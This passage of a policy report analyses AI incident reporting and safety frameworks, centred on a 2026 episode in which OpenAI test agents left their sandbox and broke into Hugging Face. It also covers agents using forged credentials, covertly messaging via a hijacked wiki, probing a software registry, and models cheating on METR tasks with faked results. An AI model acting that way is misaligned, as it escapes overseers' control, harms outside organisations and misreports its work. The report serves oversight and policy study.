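Social Security pensions offer a simpler precedent. Congress fixed the formula that ties them to inflation, so the agency can announce each year's increase without asking for public comment, and anyone can check the increase against the published price index. Outsiders can't check a retrained model as easily, so the agency using it would need to publish enough about its data and tests for independent experts to check it, while keeping individual records private.

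OMB's memorandum encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. For example, one review could cover the same document-sorting tool in several offices. But the offices may serve different people, so each would still need its own monitoring.

*Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes that British departments record how a system behaves in its first weeks of use. They would then set operating bands, the ranges within which its results should stay, and investigate when a result falls outside them. The paper's example is a program that sends letters to the right staff, with bands for accuracy, delay and differences between groups. Departments have not yet evaluated the proposal in practice.

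Bands set this way detect change, so they work only if the system was right at the start. Robodebt used the same faulty method from its first weeks, so a stable error rate would have looked normal. An agency should check a sample of decisions against the law and each person's full records before setting the bands, and reset them if a tribunal rejects the method.

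## Incident reporting after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can test a new model for months before outsiders know it exists. Governments therefore depend on these companies to file incident reports when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and American reporting laws might not have required OpenAI to tell anyone.

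### From the first warning to the disclosure

Hugging Face runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and had turned off the filters that normally stop customers from using the models for attacks. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions by themselves, in a closed test environment without direct internet access. Some agents that were stuck on their exercises left the environment, which nobody had told them to do, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in to look for them.

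Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission during training |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; it blocks a known route and later restarts its tests |
| 11–12 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
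| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its tests to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report; the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research publish their own |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell whose model was behind them. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data but gained nothing on the test, because many of them already had an answer that OpenAI's grading would have accepted. Of the exercises the agents discussed with each other, 93% came from a group of 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

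OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists missed signals, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The managers who handled the 5 July incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of this communication in May. OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

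The sighting in May was a near miss, a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. OpenAI's security alert came nearly eight weeks later.

### Whether the breach was a critical safety incident

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Only California's law was in force in July, since the other two take effect at the start of 2027. The three laws define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). An incident must fall into one of four categories:

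1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The laws reserve this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
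4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI lost control of its agents for more than a week, but nobody was hurt. The breach could therefore count as a reportable incident only under the rule on deception, and each part of that rule is open to argument.

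In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI's August account describes agents using forged administrator credentials and passing messages through channels they were not supposed to use. That looks more like deception than anything public in July, but the agents may only have been getting past obstacles, without trying to mislead OpenAI's staff.

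The exemption for tests is easier to settle, because its wording supports Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading. It covers a test designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour, whereas OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking against set targets inside a closed environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exemption more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

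Catastrophic risk is the hardest part to prove, because the damage was small. But SB 53's list of catastrophic risks includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the breach was a minor example of both. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents. A developer's lawyer could reply that the breach revealed an existing risk without showing that the risk had increased.

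California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their reading of the law is defensible, but it exposes a flaw in how the legislature wrote it. A developer has to work out what its model did, and how dangerous that was, before it knows whether it must report, even though the purpose of a report is to help officials answer those questions.

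Even if the law had applied, the state would have learned little. SB 53 requires a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. OpenAI's first public statement (2026) already contained more than that. Outside experts wanted much more. Helen Toner of Georgetown University urged the company to share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Arnold and Llerena listed what officials would need to know, including how secure the test environment was, how long detection took, whether similar incidents had happened before and how OpenAI would restart its tests. The August report answered many of these questions.

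The incident does not show that voluntary disclosure is enough. OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had published news of the attack. As of KQED's July report, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Other developers may have had no such failures, or may not have disclosed them.

### The European duty and unreleased models

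Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It isn't clear whether this duty covers what a model does before release. Article 73 sets a separate duty for high-risk systems such as hiring tools.

The case against coverage rests on the Act's definitions. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese news site, points out that the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company also becomes a provider only when it places a model on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal research prototype it never intended to release. On this reading, the Act would never require OpenAI to report anything that model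 did.

Exempting everything before release is hard to reconcile with Article 55, which also requires providers to assess the systemic risks that may come from a model's development. In addition, one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not a prototype. According to OpenAI, agents running on Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

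Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Sol's part in the breach shows how that could happen. If every agent in the next breach runs on an unreleased model, the broader argument about development would be the only one left for requiring a report. The exemption would then cover the models that developers are most likely to run with safeguards turned off.

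OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, so nobody has had to rule on the question yet, but it may soon matter. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI over the breach and Anthropic over a model that had gained access to outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) gives the number of organisations as three and reports lawyers' view that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act.

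### Deadlines, recipients and powers

The EU's deadlines come from its code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can choose to sign. OpenAI has signed all of it.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
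| Usual deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If the reporting period began on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, the European deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach was 25 July, and California's would have been 4 August. Illinois uses the same definition of an incident as the other two states, so a different deadline there would not make any incident reportable that they miss.

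The required content differs more than the deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer must also describe any failures of its safeguards and any patterns from its monitoring that may be connected to the incident, including data on near misses. A complete report on the July breach should therefore have covered the warning signs from May. But a developer has to report this information only after a serious incident has happened, which is too late to prevent that incident.

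California's law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power of its own to investigate a report. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request access to them. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began and less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Until then, European officials could not force a company to answer. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

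The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the office found these insufficient. The questions cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Companies that supply incomplete information risk a fine.

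The office may struggle to use what it receives. Its unit for evaluating advanced models has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, or about one for each company that got a request. Five members of the European Parliament warned in May that the office's resources didn't match its tasks. The office had also had trouble getting access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, while bank examiners rarely have trouble getting access to a bank's records.

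### Incidents that fall below the thresholds

In spring 2026 OpenAI agents took over a dormant wiki for German software developers and used it for about two months to pass messages to each other. They left roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers found the posts and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day and acknowledged not having disclosed it publicly, although its leaders had known for weeks.

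Nobody was injured and nothing was stolen, so the wiki episode fits none of the American categories that require harm, and it would be hard to argue that it showed a catastrophic risk. Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the episode in Europe. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had sent a report, while Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says it did not report the episode. The Commission would not give the date of the report, so outsiders can't judge whether it arrived without undue delay.

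Euractiv also describes a May incident involving RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers say OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission knew of the incident but had received no formal report. Anthropic has reported unintended visa applications by its AI. Such applications could cause trouble for officials and for anyone named in them, but they too would fall below the American thresholds.

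The wiki matters most of these because agents that should have worked separately found a place to exchange messages there, as agents did again in July. An early report might have led other developers to look for similar behaviour in their own tests. It might not have prevented the breach, because people inside OpenAI had seen the warning signs and the company still didn't stop.

OpenAI has since published a voluntary policy for such cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September. It came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Six reports from one company in that time suggest that there is a good deal to learn from cases below the legal thresholds. But OpenAI decides which cases count, and its competitors don't have to follow its policy.

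### Washington's response and New York's rules

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or switch off any model that cost $100 million or more to train. That ability could limit the damage from a breach, but only after someone notices it. In July, OpenAI was able to stop its tests but took about a week to discover that it needed to.

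In October 2026 a White House task force demanded disclosures from AI developers. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also set out voluntary practices. A demand for disclosures can reveal facts about past incidents faster than a new law could, as NHTSA's letters to Waymo did, but it doesn't by itself oblige anyone to report future incidents. Voluntary practices can help a company that wants to handle incidents well, but officials can't use them to make an unwilling company disclose anything.

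New York, meanwhile, has a rulemaking under the RAISE Act. Arnold and Llerena consider the power to write such rules essential, because officials will learn which events matter only as reports come in. Rules could require answers to the questions OpenAI left open in July, and New York could revise the rules without returning to the legislature. The rules probably couldn't remove the requirement of death or injury, because the legislature wrote it into the definition. Companies will therefore have to report incidents to New York within 72 hours, but under the same definition that California says the July breach did not meet.

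### Reporting near misses and internal failures

GovAI recommends that developers' reporting duty cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena make a similar proposal. They would have developers report an event if officials could learn something new about the risks from it, for example because it was unexpected, involved advanced hacking or biological skills, or exposed a security failure.

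Companies could fairly object that "unexpected" is a vague test, since models often surprise their developers. METR found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, and one submitted a screenshot of a fake web app instead of updating the real one. Few officials would want a report on every case like that. A narrower rule could require a report whenever a model reaches a system or uses a password without its developer's authorisation. Staff can check this from logs without deciding whether the model deceived anyone. The rule would have covered the May sighting, the July breach and Anthropic's three cases.

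The regulator's workload is another serious objection. Suppose 30 companies each send five reports a month, and each report takes two days to assess (the numbers are invented). A unit of 36 people, with about 720 working days a month, would spend 300 of them, or over 40% of its time, on reports that mostly concern harmless events. If each company instead sent one summary every three months, and each summary took five days to assess, the unit would spend 50 days a month, or about 7% of its time.

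Arnold and Llerena favour such periodic reports for most events, with a short immediate notice for the few that need a quick response. This also suits the developer, whose engineers should be free to contain a breach instead of writing about it. The disadvantage is delay. A summary due at the end of June would have reached officials about a month after the May sighting, though still before the breach, but one covering July to September would have come far too late.

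A reporting duty that depends on a company's own risk assessments could encourage companies to look less carefully for problems, because those that find fewer have fewer to report. Arnold and Llerena would prevent this by setting minimum requirements for the assessments.

### Outside investigations and the records they need

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the attack, and METR and Redwood Research examined how the models had behaved. No reporting law required this much outside scrutiny. But GovAI notes that the limited scope of the voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered, and it wants independent investigations to be compulsory after sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU's rules don't require such investigations.

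An investigator would see the company's trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. The published findings should therefore omit the methods of attack, but the company should not be left to investigate itself. Delay is a harder problem, because if an investigation took as long as the NTSB's investigation of Waymo may take, the developer could have replaced the model several times before the final report. A short preliminary report on what failed would be more useful to other developers than a complete report two years later.

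Investigators also need evidence. Hugging Face had records of thousands of actions but couldn't identify the model. OpenAI had the records that linked the attack to a test, much as only Cruise had the full video of its crash. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and making it easier to trace an agent to its developer.

An AI agent that breaks into a system may not show an identifying label, so preserved logs seem more dependable than labels for tracing it. A company under attack could publish a few technical traces, and each developer could search its own records for a match. This wouldn't identify an attacker using a freely downloadable model on a private computer. Detailed logs are also expensive to store and may contain customers' information, so it would make sense to start by preserving logs from training runs and internal tests, where customers' data are less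 of a concern and safeguards are often weakest.

### Confidentiality, penalties and candour

A company's lawyers will usually advise it to disclose as little as possible, since a frank report can become evidence in a lawsuit. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours, which would protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. GovAI would test safe harbours in a pilot first.

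American aviation offers a precedent. Pilots can report their mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA rather than the regulator, and the regulator generally won't penalise an unintentional violation that the pilot reported promptly. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and treats who receives the reports, a regulator or another agency, as a separate design choice.

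If a safe harbour is too broad, a careless developer could avoid the consequences of an incident by reporting it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's agents did, it would likely count as a criminal violation. Regulators could reasonably limit the safe harbour to reducing their own penalties for incidents a company reports promptly, leaving victims such as Hugging Face free to sue. Companies would then have less reason to report incidents with victims, but the victims may disclose those incidents themselves.

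The size of the penalty for not reporting also matters. Suppose a report would cost a company $10 million in legal fees and lost business. If the fine for not reporting is $1 million, silence is cheaper even if the company is certain to be caught, leaving aside damage to its reputation. A European fine of 3% on a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, so reporting is cheaper once the chance of being caught and paying the full amount exceeds about 1.7%. Real fines are often well below the maximum, but the European penalty would still be a stronger incentive to report. However, a company can justify silence under the European rules by claiming that they never covered an unreleased model.

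Confidentiality makes it easier to report frankly but harder for others to learn from the reports. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of information about companies' internal use of AI, since federal agencies may be the only ones able to act on it. They also propose sharing reports with allied governments and warning companies that have the same vulnerability. California will publish yearly summaries without names, starting in 2027. There are so few frontier developers that readers may guess which company a summary describes, so officials will be tempted to make the summaries too vague to be useful. Sending the technical details only to other developers' security teams and giving the public a plain account of the failure would reduce this problem.

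### Following up the repair

After the breach, OpenAI locked away the research model, isolated its test environments more strictly, and began requiring monitoring of the models' reasoning in tests like these. It also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

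These are sensible changes, but a developer that reports an incident in California doesn't have to show that its repair works. Under the EU's rules, a report should cover the corrective measures, and a Commission spokesperson said companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about them. GovAI would go further by requiring developers to plan their repairs, having someone check that they carry out the plans, and making sure other companies hear the lessons.

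Bank examiners similarly verify a repair before closing a finding. AI regulators have fewer people who could do this, and a developer could object that outsiders would slow down urgent security work. As with Waymo's software, the developer could make the repair at once and have outsiders test it afterwards, but it should not restart the dangerous tests until they have done so. This could prevent a repeat of what followed OpenAI's first repair in early July, when it closed the route it knew about, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet.

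## Safety frameworks that frontier developers write and revise

SB 53, the California law on incident reports, also requires frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which are published documents describing how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Each developer chooses the tests, danger levels and precautions in its framework. It may revise the framework as it learns more, and the state can fine it for breaking the current version.

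Companies were writing safety frameworks before any law required them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these voluntary frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Basing the laws on them made sense because nobody knows for certain which tests predict danger, and developers know their own models best. The arrangement resembles the change plans for American medical devices, except that the FDA agrees to those plans beforehand, while no official has to approve a safety framework.

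### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a safety framework from companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the precautions tied to those thresholds, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The company must describe its approach to each topic, but the law sets no minimum standard for the precautions.

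The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the justification. A developer could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day and explain the change almost a month later. A prosecutor could argue that the old text binds the company until it publishes the new one, but the law doesn't settle the point.

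When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. For models that only the developer uses, it instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, and lawmakers also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

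Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a fine. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation, which matters because outsiders can rarely see whether a company has followed its framework.

### The European code and the Illinois audits

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks its signatories for a similar framework. A template from METR (2025), based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, includes sections on identifying risks, deciding which are acceptable, reducing them, and estimating when models will reach higher risk tiers.

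OpenAI, a signatory, applies the code through its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It assesses the framework at least every 12 months and writes a repair plan if it finds that it hasn't followed the code. It also promises to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident. Every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't update a report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code.

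Linking a reassessment to an event is better than waiting for a date, but the company still judges whether the event was serious enough.

Illinois's law, SB 315, requires outside audits but is otherwise very similar to those of California and New York, according to DLA Piper (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also mentions rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

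California nearly adopted the same idea. A draft of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law does not include this requirement.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*, which predates SB 53. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

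The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developer, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework and may therefore have violated SB 53.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI responded by calling the framework's wording ambiguous. The company said that the safeguards apply only if a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It said it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

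The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out this autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said the company should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

Whatever the wording meant, OpenAI handled uncertainty inconsistently. It applied the cybersecurity safeguards without proof that the model needed them, but left out the misalignment safeguards because its imperfect tests had found no autonomy. If it had been equally cautious about both uncertainties, it would have applied both sets of safeguards.

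The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, raised the complaint again in July after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026). Those agents had reportedly worked by themselves for days. OpenAI could therefore no longer use a lack of autonomy to explain missing safeguards on the newer models, though the incident doesn't prove that the February model could have done the same.

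Several experts also thought the July models had reached the framework's "Critical" level. At that level, OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston himself noted that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", which the breach may not have demonstrated. OpenAI didn't directly answer Nolan's question about the level.

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and said that its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Some training and testing of its next model, Astra, continued under stricter security. In September, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level (*Path to Astra*). The halts delayed some of OpenAI's training, but the company itself decides when a model has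 reached the Critical level and which safeguards are enough to end a halt.

### Two frameworks at one company

In May 2026, after the complaint and before the breach, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document for meeting legal requirements. OpenAI names this document as its framework under California's law. It still uses the Preparedness Framework, which sometimes goes further than the law requires.

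The difference matters most at the highest level of cyber risk. The two documents describe that level in nearly the same terms, but the legal one doesn't explicitly promise to halt development there. It says OpenAI won't release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

A prosecutor could still use the older document against OpenAI. OpenAI says that this document and its legal framework together describe its practices, and SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But that ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If OpenAI sincerely promised a halt in the older document and later changed its mind, the state would have a weaker case than if the promise were in the legal framework.

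### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each one required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes a safety roadmap, risk reports with provisions for external review, and recommendations for the whole industry. The old policy was binary, whereas the new one allows a range of responses. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to fix shortcomings it had found over more than two years and to make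 its decisions more transparent.

The argument about competitors has some force, because a less careful company might build the same capabilities first if Anthropic stopped alone. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and any developer could use the same reasoning to avoid any expensive precaution. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a comparable one (Fortune, 2025). If companies tie their standards to their rivals' behaviour, one careless release can lead several of them to loosen their frameworks.

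In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word. The company can reply that it had always described the policy as something it would keep updating, and it also calls the policy voluntary. Even if the policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, SB 53 would have allowed the change, provided the company published the change and a justification in time.

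OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training shows that a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. But a company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to pause and for how long. Under Anthropic's old policy, outsiders could at least ask whether the company had met a stated condition for pausing.

### Revising a standard when it starts to bind

Safety frameworks need revision because the first versions were based partly on guesses about models that didn't exist yet. A company that couldn't change its tests would waste effort on ones that no longer measured anything useful. Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy between April and May 2026, each with a marked-up comparison. If each had needed a new law or a year of public comment, even harmless corrections would have been delayed.

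A developer has the strongest reason to revise a threshold when it is about to delay a product. By then the developer may also have learned that the threshold was poorly set, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason led to the revision. A useful justification would therefore present the evidence for the change and explain why the company would have made it even with no model waiting for release. SB 53 requires a justification but doesn't specify what it must contain.

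Holding developers to their own promises also discourages them from making ambitious ones. A promise to halt at a defined level is much easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate measures." Johnston described SB 53's minimum as little more than a duty to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

### Models that change between checks

Developers keep training their models, connecting them to new tools and giving them longer tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's score on a test of dangerous ability doubles every four months. The score grows by a factor of $2^{3/4} \approx 1.7$ between quarterly checks and $2^{3} = 8$ between annual ones, so a safety margin that looked adequate in January could be gone by spring. The assessments in a quarterly summary may also be older than the summary itself, because SB 53 sets a schedule for sending summaries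 but not for making assessments.

Small updates can also add up unnoticed, as in the home-care example. Suppose a developer reassesses a model only when an update raises the score by more than 5% over the previous version. Ten updates of 4% each would raise the score by 48% without triggering a reassessment. If the developer instead compared each update with the last version it had fully assessed, the second update would trigger a reassessment, because the score would have risen by 8.2%.

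OpenAI's six-month check under the European code looks for changes since the last update of the report, which is the better baseline. SB 53 requires each developer to describe how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, but lets the developer choose the method. A company could therefore use the weaker baseline and still follow its framework.

A model's capabilities can grow without retraining, for example when staff give it internet access or more computing time. OpenAI's legal framework partly accounts for this by treating the result of a single test as a lower bound on what a model can do and listing new integrations among the reasons to update a report. But it covers internally used models only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight. The July breach came mainly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

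Companies can monitor such models far more often than a state can. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in one developer's internal monitoring, and the developer then expanded the monitoring. A system OpenAI described in August inspects a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text, and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. OpenAI estimates this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitors.

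Monitoring of this kind can stop a dangerous run, but it may miss behaviour that its designers didn't anticipate, and officials don't see the alerts. California could ask developers to report the number of serious alerts and paused runs in their quarterly summaries. Developers could also schedule the assessments around development work instead of fixed dates. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

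### Ways to limit loosening

Fixed minimums would prevent developers from revising some of their duties. They would also address Anthropic's complaint about competitors, at least for those under the same law. But legislators could set the wrong number. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers every year from 2027, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

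Minimum requirements would therefore last longer if they specified procedures and left the scores to the framework. A law could require developers to assess a model before using it extensively inside the company, compare it with the last version they assessed, and monitor it whenever it can run code. A rule requiring a pause at a set level of capability would be harder to write, because the dispute over "Critical" shows how much experts and a developer can disagree about whether a model has reached that level.

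Outside audits would help establish the facts. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have checked which safeguards protected GPT-5.3-Codex and how strong the evidence on autonomy was. But an annual audit might come many months after a release. Illinois's auditors will also check compliance with a law that lets developers write their own frameworks, so a company could pass by following a weak one. Because the developer hires the auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid offending it. Independent validators in banks face the same problem.

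OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes an arrangement in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover on-site work, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors inside the company could notice a change long before an annual auditor would, but no law requires OpenAI to keep inviting them.

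Requiring advance notice would be the most direct way to deal with last-minute changes. A developer could tighten its framework at once but would have to publish any loosening 30 days before relying on it. The rule would need to cover new interpretations as well as new wording. To release GPT-5.3-Codex under its narrower reading in early February, OpenAI would have had to publish that reading in early January, giving critics and officials time to object before the release.

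Some revisions loosen one part and tighten another, as Anthropic's did. A workable test for loosening would be whether the new text permits anything that the old text forbade. Anthropic could then have started its external reviews immediately while keeping its pause commitment in force for another 30 days. Advance notice wouldn't stop a determined company from weakening its framework, but it would be easy to add. SB 53 already requires the new text and a justification, so legislators would only have to move the deadline from 30 days after a loosening to 30 days before it.

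## What the cases share, where they differ and how gaps can be closed

The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | Measured | Who sees it | Who can order a correction | Time limits | What needs new approval | What revises the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries, malfunctions | FDA and the public | FDA, though makers start most recalls | None for a gradual decline | A significant change outside an authorised plan | Congress, or FDA guidance |
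| Utah prescribing pilots | Doctors' agreement with the AI, complaints, harm | The state AI office | The office | 12-month terms | An extension; for Doctronic, also lighter review | The legislature or licensing agency |
| EU high-risk systems | What the provider's plan lists; serious incidents | The provider; authorities after an incident or on request | National authorities or the AI Office | 2–15 days to report; at most 15 working days to correct | A substantial modification | EU legislation, Commission guidance |
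| US self-driving cars | Crashes | NHTSA; the public in part | NHTSA, after a hearing; California can suspend permits | 5 days for serious crashes | Nothing federally; some states require permits | NHTSA, by order or by notice and comment |
| US banks | Predictions against outcomes | The bank and its examiners | Examiners, for material financial harm or a breach of law | Set case by case | Nothing; the bank validates its own models | The supervisors, by guidance or rule |
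| Public agencies | Appeals; in US federal agencies, also performance | The agency; tribunals, one case at a time | Courts, or the agency itself | No general limit | A change that counts as a new rule | Notice and comment, or an emergency rule |
| Frontier incidents | Events above a legal threshold | State offices, the EU's AI Office | The developer; the AI Office can investigate and fine | 24 hours to 15 days to report | Nothing | Legislatures; in New York, also an agency |
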